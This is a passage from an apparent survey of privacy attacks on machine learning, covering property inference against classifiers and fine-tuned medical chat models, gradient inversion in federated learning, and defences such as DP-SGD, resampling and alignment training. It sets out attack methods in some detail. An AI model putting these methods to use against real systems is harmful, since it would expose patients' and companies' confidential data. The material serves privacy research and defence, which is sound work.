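For an accuracy of 95%, the numerator is $\log 0.19 = -1.66$. If the shares are 50% and 100%, $r$ is 0.5 and the result is $-1.66/-0.69 = 2.4$ records, which Suri and Evans round up to 3. If the shares are 50% and 52%, $r$ is about 0.96 and the result is about 42 records.

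These numbers are lower limits and can be far below the number of records an attacker would need. Telling 50% from 52% by sampling, with 95% accuracy, would take about 6,800 records. The formula gives 42 because its bound on accuracy is very loose when the shares are close. For 50% against 20%, an accuracy of 90% gives an $n_{\text{leaked}}$ of about 2, while the best test on actual samples would need 16. A low $n_{\text{leaked}}$ therefore doesn't mean that the attacker could have learned as much from one or two patients.

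Direct estimates have a simpler formula. If the true share is $a$, the share in a random sample of $n$ records has an average squared error of $a(1-a)/n$. Suri and Evans turn this around:

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{a(1-a)}{\text{squared error}}$$

If half the patients are women and the squared error is 0.001, the attacker learned as much from the model as from 250 randomly sampled records. But with this version of the measure, an attacker can get credit for guessing blindly. If the true share is 40%, always answering 50% gives a squared error of 0.01, which is equivalent to learning from 24 records, even if the attacker never looked at the model. Direct estimates are easier to judge by comparing their error with that of the blind guess.

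### Results, and why some earlier ones were too good

The table gives Suri and Evans's results for several data sets. Each $n_{\text{leaked}}$ value is a median over many pairs of shares. It is based on the best of three attacks: the loss test, the threshold test and the weight-reading classifier. The last column gives the squared error of direct estimates, with the error from always guessing 50% in brackets.

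| Data and the model's task | Property | Smallest difference in shares detected with 75% accuracy | $n_{\text{leaked}}$ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, predict income | Women | 50 points | 0.2 | 0.053 (0.1) |
| Census, predict income | White people | 60 points | 0.1 | 0.091 (0.1) |
| Celebrity faces, detect smiles | Women | 50 points | 0.3 | 0.030 (0.1) |
| Celebrity faces, predict gender | Young people | 60 points | 0.2 | 0.047 (0.1) |
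| Hand X-rays, predict age | Girls | 20 points | 6.2 | 0.001 (0.04) |

Most of these models leaked little. On the census data, direct estimates of the share of white people were hardly better than the blind guess. The X-ray models leaked far more, although the patient's sex wasn't a separate field in their input. Models of a citation network leaked even more about its average number of links, with a median $n_{\text{leaked}}$ of about 31. Suri and Evans couldn't explain why some data sets leak so much more than others.

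Ganju and colleagues had earlier reported 97% accuracy in telling models trained on census data with 38% women from those trained on data with 65%. Suri and Evans reproduced this figure with the original set-up, but accuracy fell to 62% when they gave the attacker and the trainer separate records, kept the training sets the same size, and made sure that changing the share of women didn't also change the share of people with high incomes. They explain in *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021), a shorter version of the work, that these steps reduce the risk that the attacker's classifier is detecting some other difference between the data sets.

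The effect was even larger with a model that detects hijacked computers in a network. When the trainer and attacker drew on the same pool of data, ten reference models were enough for almost perfect accuracy. With separate data, no attack was more than 63% accurate. However, the weight-reading classifier could still tell extreme cases apart. It distinguished census data with no white people from census data with 87% white people more than 99% of the time.

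The KL attack then showed that the stricter tests had also underestimated some risks. The table compares attacks on models trained with a share of either 50% or 20%, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Data and the model's task | Property | Threshold test | Weight-reading classifier | KL attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer census data, predict income | Women | 50.0% | 78.6% | 89.8% |
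| Texas hospital records, predict procedure | Women | 50.0% | 50.0% | 89.3% |
| Celebrity faces, detect smiles | Women | 54.4% | 57.6% | 89.6% |
| Celebrity faces, detect open mouths | Wavy hair | 52.0% | 92.0% | 56.8% |
| Hand X-rays, predict age | Girls | 90.0% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The older attacks found nothing in the hospital models, but the KL attack was right about nine times in ten. It usually beat the white-box attack, despite having less access. Anyone who has the weights can also query the model, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as good as the KL attack, and the existing one was missing information.

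Suri and colleagues also measured how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Averaged over many proportions of women in the census data, the KL attack was 82.5% accurate with 50 reference models per population. Accuracy fell to 73% with only five reference models, and to 77% if the service returned only labels. On the face data, it fell from 85% to 71% when the attacker built reference models on a ready-made face recogniser and the victim trained a network from scratch. All these attackers had data that matched the victim's population in every other respect. Such data would often be hard to obtain.

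### Fine-tuned language models

If a model generates data, attackers can infer a property more directly by generating many samples and counting how many have it. *QuanText* (2026) describes this approach for image generators, where it assumes that the generated images have the same mix of properties as the training images.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, applied property inference to language models fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. They fine-tuned some models to predict the whole conversation (chat-completion mode) and others to predict only the doctor's reply (question-answering mode). The difference matters because patients usually reveal their sex in their own messages, for example by mentioning a pregnancy.

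The generation-based attack has the model continue an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." Huang and colleagues generated 2,000 texts for each of three prompts, had GPT-4o label the sex of each patient, and calculated the share of women. For their other attack, they fine-tuned at least 35 reference models on data in which between 20% and 80% of patients were women, generated about 100,000 texts from each prompt, and measured how often certain words appeared. They then trained another model to predict the share of women from these frequencies. In chat-completion mode, the frequencies of words such as "his" and "female" correlated almost perfectly with the share.

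They tested the attacks on models whose training data contained 30%, 50% or 70% women. The table shows the average error for Llama 3, in percentage points:

| Attack | Chat-completion mode | Question-answering mode |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Ask the model for the share | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Generate texts and count | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Word frequencies and reference models | 3.9 | 8.8 |

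Asking the model directly was nearly useless. Counting patients in generated texts was very accurate in chat-completion mode, where the model had learned to write patients' messages, and 500 texts were enough to bring the error below two percentage points. In question-answering mode, counting was worse than a blind guess. The original Llama 3 wrote about 63% of patients as women, and fine-tuning on the doctors' replies did little to correct this. An attacker could use reference models to partly correct for that bias, but only by starting from the right public model. In a test with the wrong one, the error rose to about 20 points in question-answering mode but hardly changed in chat-completion mode.

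Diagnoses appear in both the patient's message and the doctor's reply, so the generation-based attack worked in both modes. In chat-completion mode with Llama 3, it estimated the share of conversations about mental disorders (actually 5.1%) to within 0.6 percentage points and the share about digestive disorders (12.7%) to within 1.8. For childbirth (10.6%), it was off by 4.6 points. The original model rarely wrote about childbirth, possibly because its safety training discouraged such topics.

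All these conversations came from one collection. When testing attacks that infer the share of women, Huang and colleagues also removed conversations in which the patient's sex was unclear. For the attack that uses reference models, they gave the attacker data that differed from the victim's only in that share. Attacks on a hospital's own notes could be less accurate.

### Is it a leak if the model is only doing its job?

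Shokri and colleagues pointed out that a useful model has to reveal general patterns, so it may seem strange to object when someone extracts them. Suri and Evans acknowledge that their attacks are hard to distinguish from what machine learning is meant to do. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) adds that the properties of a whole data set can embarrass the developer but can hardly reveal anything private about a particular person.

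This is convincing when the property is part of the task. A model that predicts disease from symptoms has to learn which diseases go with which symptoms, and nobody can hide that and keep the model useful. But a model that estimates age from X-rays has to learn only how bones change with age, and perhaps how this differs between girls and boys, not how many girls were in the training set. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) lists three sources of leakage: the relationship between inputs and labels, a model whose built-in assumptions don't suit the data, and the limited size of the training set. Of these, the developer wants the model to learn only the relationship between inputs and labels.

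In the experiments on faces, models leaked a property with no obvious use for their task. Having wavy hair was almost uncorrelated with having an open mouth. Yet the weight-reading classifier inferred how common wavy hair had been in the training data of a model that detected open mouths, with 86% accuracy on average. The KL attack, which used only the model's predictions, averaged 62%. Its accuracy didn't rise steadily across four pairs of tasks and properties with increasing correlation, so a weak correlation with the task doesn't guarantee that a property won't leak.

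Property inference can also expose commercial secrets, which were the original concern of this research. A bank might share a fraud detector but not the volume of its transactions, and a shop might not want competitors to know that most of its customers have low incomes. Companies already protect such figures in other contexts, and the figures are just as useful to a competitor if a model reveals them by accident. Such a leak is certainly a breach of confidentiality, though whether it should also count as a privacy breach depends partly on the definition.

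The argument that individuals are safe also fails for very small groups, as it did for small batches. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* makes an exception for a smartphone that uses its owner's health measurements in federated learning. Even in a large data set, a narrow property can single someone out. For example, an attacker might test whether the data include a 52-year-old woman from a certain village with a certain rare disease. Chaudhari and colleagues describe such existence tests as a generalisation of membership inference, because the attacker doesn't need the person's full record.

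Researchers have proposed black-box audits that use the same methods, but an auditor needs more reliable results than a curious competitor does. The weight-reading classifier could lead to a false accusation if it responded to a difference in the data unrelated to the property. A developer could also hide an imbalance by using the defences that protect legitimate secrets.

### Defences

Deleting the sensitive field is not enough to prevent property inference, because other fields often correlate with it. In images, as with the X-rays, the attribute may be visible even if no field records it. Adding noise during training also works poorly, and differential privacy provably doesn't rule out property inference.

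Suri and colleagues tested DP-SGD on the census data and found that it did not protect against a KL attacker who trained the reference models using DP-SGD with the same settings. The attack's average accuracy rose from 82.5% with no defence to 86% with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 91.5% with the stricter $\varepsilon = 0.12$. When the attacker trained the reference models without noise, accuracy fell to 69% and 73% respectively. Developers often publish their DP-SGD settings, so an attacker could easily copy them.

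Other kinds of noise mainly made the models less accurate. Randomly changing 40% of the labels reduced the attack's accuracy on census data to 70%, but also lowered the model's own accuracy by three percentage points. On the face data, adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs, made the leak slightly worse at moderate strength. At the highest strength, it reduced the attack's average accuracy to 59%, but the model's own accuracy fell from 92% to 76%.

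Resampling was more effective. A hospital with records from 7,000 women and 3,000 men can discard 4,000 of the women's records and train on equal numbers. Across the three data sets tested, discarding records this way reduced the KL attack's average accuracy to between 54% and 59%, and the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Duplicating records from the smaller group worked about as well.

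Discarding records can leave a clue to the original proportions, though. The hospital now has 6,000 patients, while one that started with 6,000 women and 4,000 men would have kept 8,000. An attacker who resampled the reference models' data in the same way was 80% accurate on the census data, compared with 57% for an attacker who didn't. On the faces, accuracy rose from 54% to 65%, and on the X-rays there was no benefit. Resampling also changed how well the models worked for different groups. On the X-rays, precision rose for some groups and fell for others, by as much as 20%. The developer also has to know in advance which property to hide.

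*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that changes a language model's output after fine-tuning, without using the original data. Alignment training usually rewards a model for answers that people prefer, but here it rewards texts that bring the share of women in the output closer to a chosen target, such as 50%. The researchers tried two standard methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) repeatedly generates a batch of texts, rewards those from the under-represented group, and stops when the share is close enough to the target.

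They tested both on models trained in chat-completion mode on data with 30%, 50% or 70% women. The table gives the attacks' average errors in percentage points. A higher error means better protection, and always guessing 50% would give an error of about 13. F1 measures the quality of the medical answers.

| Defence | Generation-based attack | Word-frequency attack | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 0.841 |
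| Resampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 0.845 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 0.841 |

Alignment training made the generation-based attack no better than a blind guess, with no loss of quality. It only partly stopped the word-frequency attack, because it balances the patients in the output but doesn't control every word that reveals the original share. With new prompts, the frequency of "her" was still strongly correlated with the true share of women, and the defence against the generation-based attack weakened. That attack's error was 11.7 points with DPO and 7.6 with GRPO, compared with 4.2 for an undefended model.

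Resampling protected the conversations at least as well overall, but it requires the data and a new round of fine-tuning. It also reduced accuracy on a medical calculation task from 37% to 35%, while DPO and GRPO kept it at about 37%. The task provides little evidence about protection, however, because the attacks did only slightly better than a blind guess even without a defence. Huang and colleagues tested only the two attacks from 2025. An attacker who knew about the alignment training could also apply it to the reference models, and this kind of adaptation weakened DP-SGD and resampling.

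Another possible defence is to train the model to treat groups more equally. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* proposes fine-tuning on data from the other candidate population, with a penalty when the model's error rates differ between groups. This is meant to remove the performance differences that attacks such as the threshold test rely on. *QuanText* instead protects text before its owner shares it, so the method doesn't depend on which model someone later trains.

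None of these methods comes with a guarantee like that of differential privacy. One can write down a similar condition for a property of the whole population. Attribute privacy, which builds on an earlier framework called Pufferfish, requires roughly that the published result $M$ be almost as likely under one value of the secret as under another:

$$\Pr[M \in S \mid \text{share} = \alpha_0] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M \in S \mid \text{share} = \alpha_1] + \delta$$

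With a small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, no attacker could do much better than chance in the property game for these two shares. The owner must still decide which properties are secret and specify how they relate to the rest of the data. Suri and Evans argue that such definitions don't provide a general way to distinguish attacks from the statistical learning a model is meant to do. Suri and colleagues report that the first defence against property inference with this kind of theoretical basis protects answers to statistical queries and doesn't apply to trained models.

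## Reconstructing inputs from gradients and model updates

Gradient inversion can give a server in federated learning patients' exact records, sometimes from a single update, whereas property inference gives an attacker a statistic about many patients. Inversion works best when a participant computes one gradient on a small batch. It gets harder when an update mixes many records, combines many training steps or reaches the server only as part of a sum with other participants' updates, though researchers have partly overcome each of these obstacles.

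### Dividing one gradient by another

A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more adjustable number, the bias. The slope of the loss with respect to this total is the neuron's error signal, $c$. For an input $x$, the gradients of the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ are

$$\nabla_w \ell = c\,x, \qquad \nabla_b\, \ell = c$$

Suppose Ana's record is $(2, -1, 3)$ and the error signal is 0.5. The weight gradient is $(1, -0.5, 1.5)$ and the bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $(2, -1, 3)$, so a server that receives both can calculate Ana's record exactly.

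Now suppose the batch also contains Ben's record, $(0, 4, 1)$, with an error signal of 0.25. The server receives only the combined gradients, $(1, 0.5, 1.75)$ and 0.75. (Averaging them would halve both and leave their ratio unchanged.) Division now gives $(1.33, 0.67, 2.33)$, which is two-thirds Ana's record plus one-third Ben's. If Ben's error signal were $-0.25$, the result would be $(4, -6, 5)$, which resembles neither record. Batching protects Ana and Ben here because the server doesn't receive their separate error signals, so it can't separate the records from this neuron alone.

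Many networks weaken this protection by using the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron's total is negative for Ben's record, the neuron doesn't fire and his record adds nothing to its gradients. A neuron that fires only for Ana's record therefore reveals that record exactly, however large the batch is.

### Peeling a batch apart

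A passive, or "honest but curious", server follows the training procedure and only analyses the updates it receives. An active server alters the model it sends out so that the updates reveal more.

A passive server relies on some neurons happening to fire for only one record. If a neuron had an independent 50% chance of firing for each input, the chance that it fired for exactly one of 100 inputs would be about $10^{-28}$. In practice, neurons fire much less evenly, and those whose weights point away from the average image fire only for unusual images.

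Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, start from these neurons and recover other records from there. They borrow the method from erasure codes, which rebuild a message when parts of it are missing. With Ana and Ben, it would work like this:

1. A neuron that fires only for Ana reveals her record.
2. The server runs this record through its own copy of the network with each possible label, and keeps the label that predicts the observed bias gradient.
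3. The server calculates what Ana's record contributed to the neuron she shares with Ben, $(1, -0.5, 1.5)$ and 0.5, and subtracts it. This leaves $(0, 1, 0.25)$ and 0.25.
4. Division returns Ben's record, $(0, 4, 1)$.

Removing Ben's record may isolate someone else's, and so on. Step 2 also identifies blends, because the gradient computed from a blend doesn't match the observed gradient under any label. The attacker can therefore tell which results are genuine without having the originals.

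The table shows the average share of a batch that a passive server recovered. ImageNet is a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| Movement data from smartphones | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

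An earlier attack that didn't subtract recovered records recovered only about half of a batch of 100 records, even though its server altered the weights. But the new attack's success depends heavily on the data and drops sharply between batch sizes of 128 and 256. The tests used an untrained two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer, a single gradient step and high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. The attack also requires a fully connected first layer, where every neuron receives the whole input.

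An active server did better by adjusting the biases to control how many records each neuron fires for. With one batch of similar data to guide the adjustment, it recovered all the movement records in batches of 512.

When the attack recovers only part of a batch, unusual records are the most exposed, as they are in membership inference. In one batch of 256 images, the attack recovered 61 over five rounds and then stalled. Most of these were atypical images, which tended to be darker than the rest.

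### Gradient matching

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights to every part of the image, so simple division doesn't return the image. The attack that Zhu and colleagues published in 2019 searches for the input instead. The attacker starts with a random "dummy" input $x'$ and label $y'$, calculates their gradient, and compares it with the gradient $g$ that the participant sent. The attacker then changes the dummy data to reduce the difference, and repeats this until the two gradients match as closely as possible:

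$$\min_{x',\,y'}\ \left\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x'), y') - g \right\rVert^2$$

Ordinary training changes the weights to suit the data. Here the weights stay fixed and the data change.

Dummy data can match the gradient perfectly and still differ from the real record. In the one-weight model described earlier, the records $x = 2$, $y = 6$ and $x = 4$, $y = 6$ both have a gradient of $-16$. A real network has far more weights, and each adds a condition that the dummy data must meet. A bigger batch adds more unknowns and slows the search, and Zhu and colleagues had to update one dummy image at a time to get reliable results.

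"Deep Leakage from Gradients" recovered near-perfect copies of digits, faces and small photographs, but only for batches of up to eight images and resolutions of up to 64 by 64 pixels. The search needs the gradient's derivative, so the experiments replaced ReLU with a smooth function and removed the steps in which the network skips pixels. According to the paper, an attacker could attack at any point in training, but the experiments tested only untrained networks. A trained model often makes small errors on its training data, which leads to smaller gradients, and the gradient reveals nothing if the error signal is zero.

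Zhu and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the gradients and checked whether the recovered images were still recognisable:

| Variance of the noise | Model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Did the noise stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1% or less | Yes |

Adding noise to gradients stopped an early reconstruction attack only when there was enough noise to ruin the model's accuracy. The noise also provided no formal privacy guarantee, because it was added without the clipping used in DP-SGD. Setting more than about 20% of the gradient's entries to zero, starting with the smallest, also stopped the attack, and earlier work suggested that developers could remove far more than that without losing accuracy. These results are now mainly of historical interest because they don't show what would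 stop a stronger attack.

### Measuring how close an image is

Attacks on images often produce imperfect copies, so researchers need to measure how close they are. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same information in decibels (dB). If pixel values run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{1}{\text{MSE}}$$

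An MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB, and every further 10 dB means that the error is ten times smaller.

Neither measure reflects what a viewer notices. Brightening every pixel of Ana's scan by 0.1 lowers the PSNR to 20 dB, though anyone would see the same scan. Shifting a fine chequerboard of black and white pixels sideways by one pixel gives a PSNR of 0 dB, though the two images look identical. Yet a plain grey rectangle can score 14 dB if the original's pixels typically differ from their average by 0.2. A PSNR of 13 or 14 dB may therefore mean the attacker recovered nothing useful.

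The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by their average brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$, and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, which measures whether their light and dark areas coincide:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The brighter scan would still score about 0.98 where the original's average brightness is 0.5, which is closer to a viewer's judgement. But SSIM also compares pixels at the same positions, so a slightly shifted face can score badly.

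Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained neural network and compares the network's internal representations. A lower score means the images are more similar. LPIPS tolerates small shifts better, but it may favour a realistic image with the wrong details.

PSNR and SSIM can rank attacks differently from LPIPS. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) compared the attacks APRIL and GIAS, the second of which uses an image generator to produce realistic images. In one test APRIL had the better PSNR (13.4 against 11.0 dB) and SSIM (0.31 against 0.08), but GIAS had the better LPIPS (0.13 against 0.27). *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) reports that, on handwritten characters, an attack without a generator had the better PSNR and SSIM, but one guided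 by a generator towards realistic images had the better LPIPS.

None of these measures directly tests whether someone could recognise Ana. The line-up that Fredrikson and co-authors used for their face attack comes closer. The measures also average over the whole image, but the sensitive part may be tiny. If a patient's name covers 1% of a scan, a reconstruction that is correct everywhere except the name still scores at least 20 dB.

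### What image priors add

An attacker can narrow the search with a prior, an assumption about what real images look like. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so many attacks add a penalty, called total variation, for differences between them. Other attacks use averages that some networks store in their batch-normalisation layers, or search only among images that a pretrained generator can produce.

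Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, point out that an attacker may lack what these stronger priors need. Some networks have no batch-normalisation layers, and a generator usually requires training images similar to the private ones, which may be hard to get for rare medical scans. A generator can also fill gaps with plausible details that weren't in the original, so a sharp image may still be inaccurate.

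Attackers may need less information about the batch size than earlier tests assumed. If the gradients contain no noise, attackers can usually infer the batch size from the gradient of a fully connected layer. Bouros and Liavas found that moderately overestimating it generally did not worsen the reconstructions and sometimes improved them. However, they scored only the best reconstructions, keeping the same number as there were real images, which assumes that the attacker can recognise and discard the failures.

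### Servers that alter the model

An active server can isolate a record without relying on chance by giving all the neurons in a layer the same weights but different biases, so that each fires when the same weighted sum passes a different threshold. Suppose this sum is 1.2 for Ana's record, 2.7 for Ben's and 2.9 for Carla's. A neuron with a threshold of 1 fires for all three, and one with a threshold of 2 fires only for Ben and Carla. After suitable rescaling, subtracting the second neuron's gradients from the first's leaves only Ana's contribution. Dividing the resulting weight gradient by the bias gradient then recovers her record.

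Ben's and Carla's records remain blended until the server sends another model with a threshold between 2.7 and 2.9. The server may not be able to tell that they are blended. A person can see that a reconstructed photograph looks wrong, but a false row of ages and incomes may look as plausible as a true one.

*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by changing the network's last layer between rounds, which changes how much each record counts. If only one record lies between two thresholds, its contribution may grow, shrink or change sign, but the proportions between its entries stay the same. If several records lie there, the proportions in their mixture almost always change. The server keeps adding thresholds until it has certified every record.

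In the main test, one participant held 2,048 census income records and used all of them in every update. The new attack recovered every record in 11 rounds, including the income that the model was meant to predict, and produced no false ones. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds even when the researchers gave it the ideal setting for the data. After four rounds, the earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records but also produced about 430 false ones, and an attacker couldn't have told them apart. The new attack needs the participant to return with the same data for many rounds, which is more realistic for a hospital than for a phone that might take part only once.

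For image networks, many active attacks insert an extra fully connected layer at the start, which participants might notice. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, change only the weights. They use a fully connected layer that already exists deeper in the network and recover the numbers that enter it. They then work backwards to the image, using the fact that most images can be described with relatively few numbers, as in image compression. The table shows the average PSNR on ImageNet, in decibels, with the best passive gradient-matching attack they tested for comparison:

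| Batch size | Best passive attack | ARES |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.1 | 104.9 |
| 64 | 19.0 | 90.7 |
| 256 | Nothing recognisable | 41.6 |

The average of 41.6 dB could mean that all the copies were good, or that a third were practically perfect, at 100 dB, and the rest were useless, at about 12 dB.

Active attacks, unlike passive ones, leave traces in the model that participants receive, so they rely on participants not looking closely at it. Bouros and Liavas note that inspecting or auditing the model might expose such an attack.

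### Recovering text

Words are harder to recover by gradual adjustment because there is nothing halfway between "tumour" and "fracture". But language models represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers that an attacker can adjust. Zhu and colleagues adjusted these vectors to match the gradients, then replaced each one with the nearest real token. With BERT, an early language model, they recovered three sentences taken from a conference website with only small mistakes.

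Newer attacks use the structure of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In some layers, each column of the weight gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors for the tokens in the batch. If each vector had three numbers and the batch had two tokens, these sums would all lie in one plane. The vectors for those two tokens would lie in it too, but most others wouldn't, so an attacker could use the plane to rule out most wrong tokens. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so the same method can work for many tokens at once.

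An earlier attack, DAGER, checks which tokens lie in the right region. Noise shifts the region slightly, so even the correct tokens fail the check. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the vectors until they are as close to the region as possible, and combine evidence from 15 layers. They tested the attack with a passive server as the attacker, against Gemma 3, a trained Google model with about 4 billion weights, on Wikipedia passages of 16 tokens. The table gives the ROUGE-1 score, which measures token overlap regardless of order and is 100 for a perfect match.

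| Standard deviation of the noise | DAGER, 1 passage | TIGER, 1 passage | TIGER, 4 passages | TIGER, 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 92.9 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

None of these noise levels noticeably reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned model. If DAGER had been the only test, the smallest amount of noise would have seemed to give complete protection, when it actually gave almost none. Storing the gradients at lower precision also reduced DAGER's score to zero, but TIGER's fell only from 99.1 to 94.5.

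The lowest scores may reflect little leakage, since common words such as "the" can match by chance. In tests on EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that reads a whole passage at once, an older attack scored about 23 on batches of 16 passages, with or without noise. TIGER scored 60 without noise but 22 with a little noise, no better than the older attack.

Word order was also harder to recover from this model. For a single passage of 256 tokens, TIGER scored 64.5 on ROUGE-1 but 26.5 on ROUGE-L, which requires the tokens to be in the right order. The attacker would learn many of the words in Ana's medical notes but might not know which illness she had and which the doctor had ruled out.

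### Low-rank adapters

LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, greatly reduced membership inference in Ilić and colleagues' tests. It also gives gradient inversion less information. Badiya and colleagues attacked a LoRA-tuned vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches. Several different images could produce nearly the same gradient, including versions of the original with the patches in the wrong places.

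The attack was much stronger when each layer had trainable numbers that encode where each patch belongs, because the gradients of these numbers help the attacker put the patches in order. With these numbers, the PSNR of an attack that uses an image generator rose from 15.8 to 25.9 dB for a single CIFAR-10 image, and from 12.1 to 21.0 dB for a batch of four.

The server chooses a design that makes participants' data easier to recover, so the attack isn't purely passive. Badiya and colleagues still describe the server as honest but curious because it announces the design openly and the additions slightly improve the model. The unmodified attacks were much weaker, but the results otherwise give little evidence of how well a passive server could attack an ordinary LoRA model.

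### What several local steps change

With federated averaging, the server has only the weights from the start and end of a participant's local steps, which makes reconstruction harder. In the one-weight model, the first step on $x = 2$, $y = 6$ had a gradient of $-16$ and moved the weight from 1 to 1.8. A second step has a gradient of $-9.6$ and moves it to 2.28. The server can calculate the average gradient, $-12.8$, from the total change. Treating this average as a single gradient at $w = 1$, with $x = 2$ already known, gives $y = 5.2$ instead of 6.

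This error usually grows with the number of steps. Newer attacks try to reconstruct the path that the weights took. Ghosh and Bhattacharya fit a curve between the start and the end, calculate the dummy data's gradient at seven points along it, and match the weighted average to the update. The table shows PSNR in decibels:

| Attack | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 250 steps | Handwritten characters, 100 steps | Handwritten characters, 250 steps |
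|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the update as one step | 15.0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| One point on a straight line | 21.9 | 18.3 | 22.3 | 21.4 |
| Seven points on a curve | 26.5 | 23.2 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

So even 250 steps didn't prevent a fairly close reconstruction. But the networks had only four layers, and the images were at most 32 by 32 pixels. All the attacks did worse when the participant's images came from fewer classes, as they might at a specialist clinic.

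With LoRA, the attack failed after far fewer training steps. When each participant trained on 16 images for two to eight steps, Badiya and colleagues' improved attack reached only 13.1 to 13.6 dB, a score that a plain grey rectangle could match.

### What secure aggregation changes

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the participants' updates. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update looks meaningless by itself, but the random number cancels in the sum.

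For a passive server, this has the same effect as a bigger batch. If ten hospitals each use 32 scans, the server has to separate 320 scans instead of 32. In the peeling tests, even 256 images were enough to stop the passive attack from recovering most of a batch. If the attacker recovers a scan, the sum doesn't show which hospital it came from.

An active server can get around secure aggregation by sending each participant a different model. Gong and colleagues followed an earlier attack, LOKI, in which each participant's model has only a few working filters and the rest are set to zero. The working filters differ between participants, so the important parts of their gradients end up in different places in the sum. With ten participants, ARES reached an average PSNR of 53.7 dB on 320 images and 51.9 dB on 640. Secure aggregation therefore hides individual updates only if all participants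 receive the same model. They could check this by comparing, for example, short digital fingerprints of the weights they received.

### Are the tests easier than real deployments?

These tests arguably favour the attacker. The peeling attack needs a suitable first layer and a single local step, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested its passive version only on untrained networks. An attacker using TIGER must know the length of each passage. Many image tests use tiny pictures. The peeling attack in its present form would fail on McMahan and colleagues' example of federated averaging, which has 60 local steps on 600 records, and secure aggregation would make a passive attack even harder.

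Later attacks have removed several of the 2019 attack's restrictions, but mostly one at a time. TIGER works on a trained model with billions of weights, but only on short passages in small batches. Ghosh and Bhattacharya's attack handles hundreds of local steps, but only on small networks. ARES works against secure aggregation, but only if the server tampers with the model. None of these experiments shows a passive server recovering large batches from a big trained model after many local steps and secure aggregation.

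The objection is weaker if the server is dishonest, because the server often chooses the training settings. It could ask for one local step on a small batch, which would look like an ordinary design choice. Untrained networks also occur in practice, whenever training doesn't start from an existing model. An attacker who fails in most rounds may still obtain a patient's scan from one favourable round.

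The risk therefore depends on the system. A hospital that sends single gradients from a small fully connected network, without secure aggregation, is close to the conditions in which passive attacks recover exact records. A phone that takes many local steps and contributes to a securely aggregated sum is much better protected, if the server sends every participant the same model. Even then, later attacks might succeed where current ones fail. Adding noise that satisfies differential privacy is one way to get a limit that holds for any attack.

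## Reconstructing training data from a finished model

Someone who downloads a hospital's finished model doesn't see the updates that produced it. The weights combine the effects of every patient's record throughout training, so recovering Ana's scan from them is usually harder than recovering it from a single gradient. Attackers have nevertheless recovered individual images from small classifiers and nearly complete novels from large language models. To judge such results, we need to know how much the attacker or the model could have guessed.

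### The reconstruction game

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, define the game for an informed adversary:

1. The developer trains a model on a fixed set of records plus one more, Ana's.
2. The attacker receives the weights, the training method and every record except Ana's.
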